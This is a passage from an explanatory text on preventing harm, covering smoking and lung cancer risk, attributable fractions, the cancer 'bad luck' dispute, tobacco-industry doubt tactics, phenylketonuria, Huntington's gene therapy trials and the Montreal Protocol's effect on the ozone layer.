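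Risk also rises with age, by about 9% a year in these data, and keeps rising after a person stops smoking. Frick and colleagues calculate that a heavy smoker who stopped more than 15 years ago has the same risk at 67 as a continuing smoker has at 50, so stopping delays the risk by about 17 years.

Most of this evidence comes from Europe and North America. The benefits were somewhat smaller in a Korean cohort. According to Asia Business Daily's *Quit Before Age 50 to Halve Lung Cancer Risk*, people who quit before 50 had a 57% lower risk of lung cancer than people who kept smoking, and those who quit later had a 40% lower risk.

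One new result seems to contradict all this. In *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2026) followed 24,715 people from Heidelberg. They found no link between time since quitting and death from lung cancer after adjusting for how long and how heavily people had smoked.

But this adjustment changes the comparison. Take two men of 60 who each smoked for twenty years, one from 15 to 35 and the other from 25 to 45. The first man stopped ten years earlier, but he also started ten years earlier, and on the Heidelberg results their risks are about equal. No smoker has to choose between those two histories. He has to choose whether to add more years, and among the men in Heidelberg every five additional years of smoking went with a 35% higher risk of death from lung cancer. Over twenty years that compounds to a factor of 1.35⁴, or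 about 3.3. A man who smokes for twenty years less would then have about 30% of the risk, which is close to the British figure of 25% for people who stopped more than 15 years ago. (The Heidelberg estimate for men depends on only 198 deaths, so the agreement may be partly luck.)

Chen and colleagues also found that former smokers' risk stayed above that of people who never smoked, even long after they quit. On this evidence, smokers can no longer avoid much of the extra risk from the years they have already smoked, although this doesn't mean they will certainly get cancer. A 50-year-old smoker can still avoid the extra risk from future years by quitting, and this is the larger part of the total extra risk.

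Stopping is hard because nicotine is addictive, but many people manage it. Frick and colleagues followed up 1,368 people who smoked when they joined a health study and found that 664 had stopped. The participants were volunteers, so the general population might do less well. Still, Peto and colleagues estimate that by 1990 stopping had almost halved the number of lung cancers that would otherwise have occurred in Britain.

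### The attributable fraction

The usual measure of how much of a country's disease is due to smoking is the *attributable fraction*, the share of cases in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure. *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* traces the idea to a proposal by Levin in 1953.

Let p be the share of the population who smoke, and let RR be the relative risk, which is the rate of disease among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers. If the rate among non-smokers is r, the rate among smokers is RR × r. The rate in the whole population is then:

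(1 − p) × r + p × RR × r = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If nobody had smoked, the rate would have been r. The excess is r × p(RR − 1), and dividing it by the total rate gives the attributable fraction:

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose that 20% of people smoke and the relative risk is 20. Then p(RR − 1) is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, and the fraction is 3.8/4.8, or 79%. In a population of 100,000 where non-smokers get the disease at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there would be 8 cases among the 80,000 non-smokers and 40 among the 20,000 smokers each year. Without smoking there would be 10 cases, so 38 of the 48 are due to smoking.

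Estimates for real populations are similar. Damber and Larsson attributed about 80% of lung cancer in their part of Sweden in the 1970s to smoking. Crispo and colleagues put the figure at around 90% for men in Europe and North America.

The attributable fraction depends on how many people smoke as well as on how dangerous smoking is. If only 2% of people smoked, the same relative risk of 20 would give a fraction of 28%, even though each smoker would be in as much danger as before.

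### The global estimate for 2022

In *Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors*, Fink, Langselius and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of calculation worldwide, to 36 types of cancer in 185 countries. The study, from the World Health Organization (WHO) and its cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), covers 30 risk factors that people or governments can change, including smoking, alcohol, excess weight, air pollution, nine infections and 13 exposures at work. The researchers attribute 7.1 million of the 18.7 million new cases in 2022, or 37.8%, to these factors. The share was 45.4% in men and 29.7% in women. They attribute 15.1% of all new cases to smoking, the largest factor, followed by infections with 10.2% and alcohol with 3.2%.

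Smoking accounts for about 15% of all cancer cases, or about 2.8 million people, and about 40% of preventable cases. Scientific American's *More than one third of cancer cases are preventable* incorrectly reports the 15% as a share of preventable cases.

Cancer usually appears long after the exposure that caused it, so comparing this year's smoking rates with this year's cancers would give the wrong result wherever habits had changed. Fink and colleagues therefore matched cases in 2022 with exposure data from around 2012. For example, if smoking in a country fell from 40% to 20% of adults over ten years, and the relative risk is 20, the current share of smokers would give an attributable fraction of 79%, while the earlier share would give 88%.

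The ten-year lag is a compromise and is probably too short for lung cancer, since smokers build up their risk over several decades. IARC's questions and answers (2026) on the study acknowledge that the lags are simplified, that the data are poorer in some countries, and that the researchers give no formal range of uncertainty. The 37.8% figure is therefore less precise than its decimal suggests. The true share could well be higher, because the researchers left out some known causes for lack of data.

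### Why attributable cases are not all preventable

A single cancer can have several causes, so the attributable fractions for different causes overlap. Suppose lung cancer is 5 times as common as usual in nonsmokers who work with asbestos, 10 times as common in smokers who don't, and 50 times as common in smokers who do. If the people in this last group had never smoked, their rate would be 5 times the usual rate instead of 50, so smoking accounts for 90% of their cases. If they had never worked with asbestos, their rate would be 10 times the usual rate, so asbestos accounts for 80%. These percentages add up to 170% because most of these cancers needed both causes, and avoiding either one would have prevented them.

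Combining two fractions properly requires allowing for their overlap. If two exposures are independent and their relative risks multiply, fractions of 60% and 30% combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. Fink and colleagues allowed for overlap in their total, but they treated exposures largely as independent. People who smoke may also drink more, and the calculation cannot fully capture this.

The attributable fraction also assumes that someone could remove the exposure. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that better statistics cannot fix this assumption, and that one has to ask which intervention would achieve the reduction. For smoking, the formula compares the actual population with one in which nobody ever smoked, which no policy can now produce.

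The example of 48 cases a year can show how much this matters. Suppose all 20,000 smokers stop today, and their risk falls as it did in the study by Frick and colleagues. Six to ten years later their rate is 40% lower than if they had continued, so they have 24 cases a year where they would have had 40. That prevents a third of the 48 cases, although smoking caused 79% of them. After more than 15 years, with their rate 75% lower, it prevents 63%. If only a quarter of the smokers stop, it prevents about 16%. (This ignores ageing and treats all smokers as heavy ones.)

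*Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns against using such fractions to rank causes by how preventable they are, because the fractions don't account for technical, social or economic obstacles to prevention. The 30 factors in the global study also differ in who can act on them. Smokers can quit, though with difficulty, but hardly anyone can avoid polluted air by a personal decision, so governments have to provide that safeguard.

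The fraction also does not show which smokers got cancer because they smoked. Of the 40 smokers who get lung cancer each year in the example, 38 would not have got it without smoking and 2 would have got it anyway, but a doctor who examines all 40 cannot tell which 2. Smoking may also have given someone a cancer at 60 that he would otherwise have had at 70, and a count of cases by age 75 would not include that harm. We can be confident that stopping smoking prevents cancers even though we cannot name anyone whose cancer it prevented.

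### The dispute over bad luck

In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University published a paper that many journalists took to mean that most cancer is bad luck. Cells sometimes make random errors when they copy their DNA to divide, and some of these errors can contribute to cancer. *Variation in cancer risk among tissues can be explained by the number of stem cell divisions* compares 31 types of cancer. Cancer was more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often over a lifetime. The correlation was 0.81, which squares to about 0.65, so the number of divisions statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in risk between tissues.

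The correlation helps to explain why cancer is more common in the colon than in bone, but it cannot show what share of colon cancers people could prevent. The claim in headlines that two thirds of cancers are due to chance therefore doesn't follow from it. If a new pollutant multiplied the risk in every tissue by ten, the correlation would still be 0.81, even though nine tenths of cancers would then be due to the pollutant. The same limitation appears in the paper's own data on lung cancer. Smokers and non-smokers have the same estimated number of cell divisions in the lung, but the lifetime risk of the most common type of lung cancer is about 8% in smokers and less than 0.5% in non-smokers.

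Song Wu and colleagues replied in *Substantial contribution of extrinsic risk factors to cancer development* (2016). They looked for the tissues with the lowest cancer risk for a given number of cell divisions, and took that risk as the most that copying errors alone could produce. Most tissues were far above this level. They concluded that processes inside the cell account for less than 10 to 30% of lifetime risk, and external factors for the remaining 70 to 90% or more. But this method attributes to external factors whatever copying errors don't explain, including causes that nobody has identified and that may be impossible to remove.

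Tomasetti and Vogelstein returned to the subject in 2017 with Lu Li, in *Stem cell divisions, somatic mutations, cancer etiology, and cancer prevention*, this time estimating where the mutations in cancers come from. They attributed 66% to copying errors, 29% to the environment and 5% to inheritance. The 66% is a share of mutations, and they did not conclude that the same share of cancers is unavoidable. A tumour usually needs several mutations. If a smoker's tumour needed three, two from copying errors and one from tobacco smoke, then two thirds of its mutations were bad luck, but it would not have formed without the smoke. For the most common type of lung cancer, they attribute about 35% of the important mutations to copying errors, and they accept that nearly 90% of cases are preventable.

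The two sides' headline figures therefore measure different things, and a large share of mutations can be random even if a large share of cases is preventable. They still disagree about cancers with no known external cause, which one side attributes mainly to copying errors and the other suspects have causes that researchers haven't found yet. Lung cancer does have a known external cause, smoking. Chance strongly influences which smokers get it, but the number of cases depends mostly on how many people smoke and for how long.

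### Doubt as a reason to wait

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the new research on smoking. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they set up in 1954, and their plan to use it to fund research that would keep the link between smoking and disease in dispute and reassure smokers. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, calls this a strategy of producing scientific uncertainty and argues that it undercut public health campaigns and regulation. CNNMoney (2006) reports that an American judge, Gladys Kessler, later found that there had been a conspiracy and that it began at the Plaza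 meeting.

The strategy worked partly because the industry's public position contained some truth. More research was needed, as it nearly always is, and no scientist could say that a particular smoker would get cancer. But neither fact was a reason to keep smoking until the research was complete.

Suppose a man of 40 in 1954 thought there was only one chance in four that cigarettes caused lung cancer. If they did, stopping at once would cut his risk from 16% to 3%, and if they didn't, stopping would not affect his risk. (He could not have known these figures, which date from 2000.) On average, then, stopping would lower his risk by a quarter of 13 percentage points, or a little over 3. If he smoked for another ten years while he waited for better evidence and then stopped, his risk would be 6% rather than 3% if cigarettes were the cause, so the delay would raise his risk by 0.75 points on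 average. He could also stop while the research continued and start again if it showed that cigarettes did not cause lung cancer, but he could not undo ten years of smoking.

This reasoning doesn't justify every precaution. As with the doctor's fee, the decision depends on what we would have to give up and how much difference the precaution would make. Giving up cigarettes is unpleasant for an individual, but the sacrifice is small. A government that bans something useful on weak evidence might do more harm than good. The tobacco companies encouraged a different mistake, treating uncertainty as sufficient reason to do nothing, regardless of how large the risk was or how easy the remedy.

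In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's tactic. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He writes that tobacco companies asked for more evidence of a present harm, while the heads of AI companies draw attention to speculative future harms, such as the end of civilisation. In his view, this makes documented problems like discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it. He also notes that the President of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning that September, then pushed a few months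 later to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril infers the companies' motives from what they did and who benefited, whereas the tobacco case involved a known meeting and a court ruling. He says AI executives may have met secretly in 2023, but thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the warning was. A company can also profit from a true warning. Judging whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe requires evidence about the technology and the people who control it, and his article offers little on either.

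## Two inherited diseases, phenylketonuria and Huntington's

Some inherited diseases are far more predictable than lung cancer in smokers, because faults in a single gene cause serious harm in nearly everyone who has them. This harm can sometimes be prevented, even though the gene is fixed at conception. In phenylketonuria (PKU), a special diet prevents most of the damage without changing the gene. Huntington's disease has no such remedy yet, although one company claims to have slowed it.

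### A missing enzyme and a diet

Phenylalanine is one of the amino acids that make up protein. An enzyme in the liver, phenylalanine hydroxylase, normally converts it into another amino acid. A child who inherits a faulty gene for this enzyme from both parents cannot do this properly, so phenylalanine from ordinary food builds up in the blood and reaches the brain. Researchers don't fully understand how it damages the brain, but it seems to keep out other amino acids the brain needs and to disrupt the insulation around nerve fibres. About one newborn in 10,000 has the disease, according to van Spronsen, Blau and colleagues (2021), in *Phenylketonuria*.

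Without treatment, a child with the severe form of PKU typically has an IQ of 40 or lower by the age of one, often with seizures and serious behavioural problems. There are exceptions. In *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?*, van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues (2018) looked for people whose PKU went undiagnosed or untreated until after the age of seven, and who had an IQ of at least 80 despite very high phenylalanine levels. They found 59 published cases, at least 19 of them with other neurological or psychological symptoms.

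Early studies suggested that 1 to 2% of people with PKU escape intellectual disability in this way. The true share may be nearer 10%, because nobody looks for PKU in adults of normal intelligence. Of the 59 people, 45 were women and only 12 were men (two reports didn't give the sex). Many of the women were diagnosed only because they had a child with PKU or a child harmed by high phenylalanine in the womb. Presumably some men like them were never tested.

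The Norwegian doctor Asbjørn Følling linked the disability to excess phenylalanine in the 1930s, but he had no way to prevent it. In the 1950s Horst Bickel showed that a low-phenylalanine diet could prevent the severe damage if started early. But doctors usually recognised the disease only after a child had fallen behind, so the diet came too late for most families. In the 1960s Robert Guthrie developed a test cheap and simple enough to use on every newborn.

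Today a nurse takes a few drops of blood from a baby's heel in the first days of life, and a laboratory measures the phenylalanine. This test finds virtually every case. The parents then start the baby on a special formula, usually within ten days of birth, and the child grows up avoiding most high-protein foods. The table compares the results of early, late and no treatment.

| When treatment starts | Outcome |
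|---|---|
| Soon after birth | 97.7% have a normal IQ; children's average IQ is 94 to 104, depending on the study |
| After a late diagnosis | 46.3% have an intellectual disability, 28.5% are borderline and 25% have a normal IQ |
| Never | IQ is typically 40 or lower by age one; perhaps 1 to 10% escape intellectual disability |

*Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* summarises the study that produced the percentages for early and late diagnosis, which Gonzalez and colleagues conducted with 121 patients. Screening had identified 76% of the patients, so the late group probably had only about 30 people. Nearly a third of the 121 had mild or moderate PKU, which does less harm, so a child with the severe form may do worse after a late diagnosis than these figures suggest.

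The averages come from O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*. In the four studies that used the most common IQ test and had a comparison group, children without PKU scored 5 to 13 points higher on average than treated children. The researchers, several of whom work for a drug company, conclude that patients need better treatments. The more positive *Treatment goals for adults with early treated PKU* reports that treated adults do somewhat worse as a group on cognitive tests, but that their education, work and social lives are comparable to those of their unaffected peers.

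Children who stay on the diet score higher than children who abandon it, but their families may differ in other ways, as the households with and without smoke alarms did. Family differences are unlikely to explain the gap between treated and untreated children, because it is more than 50 IQ points and screening reaches careful and careless families alike. Pregnancies provide separate evidence that phenylalanine causes the damage. A woman with PKU who doesn't control her phenylalanine levels during pregnancy can have a child with brain damage even if the child hasn't inherited the disease.

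### How the chance to act disappears

Each four-week delay in starting treatment lowers IQ by about 4 points, or one point a week, according to *Patient with Phenylketonuria and Intellectual Disability*, which cites 1990 work by Smith and colleagues. At that rate, a baby who starts the diet at ten weeks instead of one would lose about 9 points, and a child who goes a full year without it would lose 52, falling from 100 to 48. Untreated children do slightly worse than that, so the estimate is at least roughly consistent with what doctors see, even if the loss isn't the same every week.

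*The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* says that a child who starts the diet late may regain some lost IQ, especially in the first four to six years of life, and mentions one case at age eight. In adults who were never treated, the diet mainly helps with other symptoms. Some of these adults become calmer, move more easily and injure themselves less, while others don't benefit at all.

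The harm from untreated phenylketonuria becomes fixed gradually. At birth, nearly all of it is avoidable. By six months, an untreated baby has suffered damage, some of which may be permanent, but the parents and doctors can still prevent the rest. In an untreated adult, the intellectual disability is a determined outcome, at least with present medicine, but the severity of the other symptoms may still depend on people's choices.

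The baby cannot act in time, and the parents have no reason to suspect anything because the baby looks healthy. So in practice the health system has to prevent the disability by testing every newborn. In a country without a screening programme, a baby with the same genes will very probably be disabled, although doctors have known about the diet for seventy years.

### Why forty repeats are enough

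Huntington's disease comes from a mutation in the gene for a protein called huntingtin. Part of the gene repeats the DNA letters C-A-G, usually fewer than 27 times. A person with 40 or more repeats will develop the disease if she lives a normal lifespan. Some people with 36 to 39 repeats develop it, and others die in old age without symptoms. One copy of the expanded gene is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent usually has a 50% chance of inheriting it. The symptoms usually start in middle age with involuntary movements, changes in behaviour or trouble thinking, and they get worse until the patient dies.

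The difference between 37 and 42 repeats is probably in how long the disease takes to develop. A blood test shows roughly how many repeats a person inherited, but Latus Bio, a company working on a treatment, explains that the stretch of repeats keeps growing throughout life in the brain cells the disease attacks. On a widely held account, a cell becomes sick only once its stretch is far longer than the inherited one. Someone who starts with 42 repeats reaches that point within a normal lifetime, while someone who starts with 37 may die of something else first.

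### AMT-130

AMT-130 is an experimental gene therapy from uniQure. Surgeons inject a harmless virus into the striatum, a region deep in the brain that Huntington's damages badly. The virus delivers genetic material that stops cells from using the gene's RNA to make huntingtin. The aim is to reduce the protein permanently with a single operation.

In September 2025, uniQure (2025) announced its three-year results. Surgeons had treated 29 people with early symptoms, 17 of them with a high dose, and 12 of the high-dose patients had reached the three-year point. The company compared these 12 with 940 similar people from Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with Huntington's without treating them. On a scale that combines movement, thinking and everyday abilities, the 12 patients had lost 0.38 points on average, a quarter of the 1.52 points lost by the comparison group. The company therefore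 reported that the therapy had slowed the disease by 75%.

The treatment slowed the disease, but the treated patients still got worse. If they continued at the same rate, they would decline as much in twelve years as the comparison group did in three. For someone who falls ill at 45, that could mean many more years of working and living independently. But the trial included only people who already had symptoms, so it could not show whether earlier treatment would prevent symptoms.

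In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told uniQure that a comparison with patients outside the trial was not enough to show that the therapy worked. By March 2026 it was recommending a new trial in which some patients, chosen at random, would have a sham operation that delivers no drug. Neither patients nor doctors would know who had received the therapy.

Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* (2026) reports an unnamed senior FDA official's reasons for wanting a randomised trial. (Despite the headline, uniQure had not yet applied for approval.) The official argued that people who have had brain surgery may do better for a time because they expect to, while people in an observational study don't get this benefit. The official also pointed to tominersen, another drug that lowers huntingtin, which looked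 promising in early studies and then failed in a placebo-controlled trial in 2021.

The official's other objection concerned ten American patients who had a sham operation in the original trial. After a year, the treated patients were doing no better than this group, even though the comparison with outside patients suggested a benefit by then. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure*, an article on a research news site written by scientists, notes that the sham group was very small and that this part of the trial was meant to test safety. The outside patients lost about half a point a year, so even a therapy that slowed the disease by 75% would make a difference of only about 0.4 points in the first year, which is too small to detect reliably with ten patients. The result is therefore weak evidence that the therapy fails, but the case for the therapy then depends on the comparison with outside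 patients.

UniQure said that the FDA had earlier accepted this comparison in writing, and that it would be wrong to keep patients under anaesthetic for hours for a sham operation. The official replied that small cuts in the scalp and about half an hour of anaesthesia would be enough.

In June 2026 the FDA agreed that the three-year results, which it had called insufficient in March, could support an application. BioSpace's *UniQure files for FDA, UK approval of first gene therapy* reports that two senior officials who had publicly criticised the therapy had left the agency by then. The application rests on the same results, so the FDA's reversal is not evidence that the therapy works.

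New results in September were weaker. uniQure (2026) reports that after four years, 12 high-dose patients had lost 0.90 points and the comparison group 1.61, a 44% slower decline, but the difference was not statistically significant. If these are the same 12 patients as in the first analysis, more than half of their loss came in the fourth year. The company also reports that decline was 80% slower at three years, with 15 patients now at that point, and 61% slower at four years on a measure of everyday abilities alone.

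The company thinks the four-year comparison understates the benefit, because 53% of the comparison group's data were missing by then and the people who dropped out had been getting worse faster. This bias can be large. Suppose that five untreated patients each lose 1 point and another five each lose 2, an average loss of 1.5. If four of the faster decliners drop out, the average loss among the remaining six is about 1.17. A therapy that limited the loss to 0.75 points would have slowed the disease by 50%, but would appear to have slowed it by 36%. The company may well be right, but patients' expectations could have biased the comparison in the therapy's favor, and nobody can say how far the two effects cancel out.

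The FDA accepted the application for review on 2 November 2026 and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, as HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports. At the end of 2026, no regulator had approved any treatment that slows Huntington's. A trial with about 200 patients should provide better evidence. It will assign two thirds at random to the therapy and the rest to ordinary care, and follow them all for three years. Random assignment makes the groups unlikely to differ much at the start. But the patients in ordinary care will not have a sham operation, so everyone will know who received the therapy, and the FDA's worry about expectations will remain.

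### What carriers and prospective parents can do

An adult who carries 40 or more CAG repeats in the Huntington's gene can take drugs for some of the symptoms, plan for the years when she will need care, or volunteer for a trial, but no proven treatment can stop her from developing the disease. She can learn from a genetic test whether to expect it, though many people at risk prefer not to know.

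She can do much more about whether her children inherit it. A clinic can create embryos by in vitro fertilisation, test a few cells from each, and transfer only embryos without the expanded gene. Each embryo has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, so if the couple have six, the chance that all of them carry it is 1 in 64. The procedure is expensive and often fails to produce a pregnancy, and the test is occasionally wrong, but it reduces a 50% risk to a very small one.

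Embryo testing lets a couple avoid having a child with Huntington's by changing which child is born, not by protecting a child who would otherwise have had the disease. It does not help a person who has already inherited the gene, who so far has no way to avoid the disease. Testing also could not eliminate Huntington's, because a stretch of 27 to 35 repeats causes no illness in the parent but sometimes grows past 35 when passed on.

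### Whether a genetic risk makes people fatalistic

Some people worry that anyone who learns of a genetic risk will reason like the patient in the idle argument and stop taking precautions. Others hope that the news will motivate people to change their habits. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) tested both ideas in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*. They combined 18 studies comparing people who received a DNA-based estimate of their disease risk with people who did not. A change in behaviour can lower the risk of all the diseases studied.

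Receiving the estimate brought no clear benefit or harm. In six studies with 2,663 participants, the odds of quitting smoking were 0.92 times as high among people who received the estimate as in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.35. If 10% of the comparison group quit, that interval corresponds to a quit rate of about 6.5% to 13% among people who received the estimate. Diet and exercise did not clearly change, and people did not become more depressed or anxious. Most of the studies had weaknesses, and the interval is too wide to rule out a modest effect. The results also have little bearing on Huntington's, because carriers cannot prevent the disease by changing their habits.

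### Not with present means, or not at all

When a doctor says that nobody can prevent Huntington's in a carrier, she means that no treatment known today does so. This is fairly simple to check by going through the treatments, none of which has been shown to work. But the claim needs a date. A doctor in 1940 could correctly have said the same about the brain damage in PKU. By the late 1960s that was no longer true, although the disease had not changed.

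A claim that nothing could ever prevent a harm also covers treatments that nobody has thought of yet, so no list of failures can prove it. It requires a general reason why every possible method must fail. Physicists have one for perpetual motion machines. They don't need to examine each new design, because the conservation of energy rules them all out. (Some researchers make a comparable claim about controlling superintelligent AI.)

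Nobody has a reason of this kind for Huntington's. What is known about its cause suggests several places to intervene. AMT-130 reduces the huntingtin protein, while Latus Bio aims to slow the growth of the repeats by reducing MSH3, a protein that drives it. In mice, its therapy reduced this growth, and late in 2026 the FDA allowed a first trial in people. If such a treatment could slow the growth enough in a young carrier, it might in effect prevent the disease, because she would die of old age before it began, as some people with 37 repeats do now.

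Still, something that hasn't been proved impossible may never be achieved. Researchers identified the Huntington's gene in 1993, and more than thirty years later patients have no approved treatment that slows the disease. For a man who already has symptoms, a disease that can't be treated with present means may as well be untreatable, because a treatment that arrives in twenty years will be too late for him. But a foundation deciding whether to pay for research needs to know whether a treatment could exist, and the lack of one today is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

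## The ozone layer and the year-2000 computer bug

Doctors can tell that the diet for phenylketonuria works by comparing treated children with untreated ones. A safeguard that protects the whole planet leaves no untreated group for comparison. If the harm doesn't occur, the safeguard may have prevented it, or the harm might not have occurred even without the safeguard.

Late in the twentieth century, governments and companies acted against two dangers. Industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, and many computers could not handle dates after 1999. Neither problem led to disaster. Scientists have strong evidence that human action saved the ozone layer, but people still disagree about how much the computer repairs achieved.

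### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans from the 1930s. dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area, But Not As Deep As Other Large Holes* (2026) explains that CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. In the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

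Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a free oxygen atom. Overall, O₃ + O becomes 2O₂, and the chlorine is free to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound, so even a few parts per billion of chlorine can do a lot of damage.

Antarctica loses the most ozone because of its winter. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and this air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of these clouds, harmless chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, ozone disappears within weeks. Scientists call an area an ozone hole when the total ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for ozone in a column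 of air. The lowest reading was 73 Dobson units, in 1994.

### What the negotiators knew in 1987

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, on 16 September 1987.

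They acted before the evidence was complete. Laboratory work supported the chlorine reactions, but nobody had firmly established that ozone was falling worldwide, and scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, shifting winds or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic hole. Researchers were flying aircraft into the hole from southern Chile that month, and they found high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) exactly where ozone was low. They announced this two weeks after the signing.

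The first version of the Montreal Protocol was a compromise that required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and provided for regular reviews of the science. Halving would not have been enough, because CFCs last for fifty years or more in the atmosphere and would have kept accumulating. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the cut with a ban, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996 and in developing countries in 2010. Negotiators could relax the limits if the theory that CFCs destroy ozone turned out to be wrong, but they had no way to remove CFCs already in the air.

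### Why every state joined

A country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it, so each had a reason to keep using CFCs while others gave them up. The treaty made staying out less attractive by restricting trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, between members and non-members.

Some invented figures show how such a rule can work. Suppose that switching to substitutes costs a country 5, and that staying outside the treaty costs it 10 times the members' share of the world market. If members have 30% of the market, staying out costs 3, so not joining is cheaper. At 70%, staying out costs 7, so joining is cheaper. Each country that joins raises the cost of staying out, and once members pass half the market, the rest save money by joining.

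Substitutes also made joining the treaty cheaper. Chemical companies had little reason to develop them while CFCs were legal and cheap, but the treaty meant there would be a market for them. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to an amendment to cut those too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

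Developing countries had done little to cause the problem and objected to paying for it. The treaty gave them an extra ten years, and in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to cover their added costs. China and India joined soon afterwards. An executive committee manages the fund, and United Nations agencies and the World Bank carry out the work, according to *Expanding the Watch* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money. It also reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

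### A model of the world without regulation

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without CFC regulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. Their model calculates chemistry, heating by sunlight and air movement together because each affects the others. When ozone disappears, the stratosphere absorbs less sunlight and cools, which changes the winds and the chemistry.

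In the simulation, the world has lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses last all year instead of one season. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light have more than doubled in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where much of the world's population lives.

The simulated tropics show why a danger should not be judged by the damage so far. Ozone in the lower stratosphere there stays constant until about 2053, then falls almost to zero by 2058, after rising air has cooled the region enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone measuring only this layer would have found nothing wrong for seventy years, and would then have had five years to act against gases that last for decades.

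The simulation describes a world that never existed, but its chemistry comes from laboratory measurements, and researchers can check models of this type against the real atmosphere. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026), for example, plots measured ozone beside the range from a group of simulations. Such checks can't cover the extreme conditions of 2065, so the 67% figure is less secure than the general conclusion that unlimited CFCs would have destroyed a great deal of ozone.

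A larger uncertainty is how governments would have acted if the Montreal talks had failed. The model assumes that nobody ever regulates CFCs, but the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. If ozone had kept falling and skin cancers had risen, governments would very probably have agreed on something by 2020. Signing a treaty in 1987 rather than ten or twenty years later therefore had a smaller effect than the gap between the simulation and reality, although a delay would still have left much more chlorine in the stratosphere for the rest of the century.

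Political forecasts can also be too pessimistic. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of the model's creators, as saying he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did and had been naive about the politics.

### Recovery in good years and bad

The last two Antarctic ozone holes were very different. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it lacked 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, according to a press release from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado (*NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026).

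The difference between the ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 came from the weather, not from the treaty succeeding one year and failing the next. The amount of chlorine hardly changes from year to year, but in 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex kept the air cold. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 3* (2025) explains that most year-to-year changes in ozone come from the movement of air, which can hide the recovery. The title of WMO's press release, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, gave one mild season too much weight.

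The levels of the chemicals themselves are better evidence. They peaked around 2000, and in the Antarctic stratosphere they have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who led the modelling study, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles, so the treaty made it roughly 9 to 16% smaller. Newman also says the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, a sign of healing, although WMO describes the 2025 onset as relatively early.

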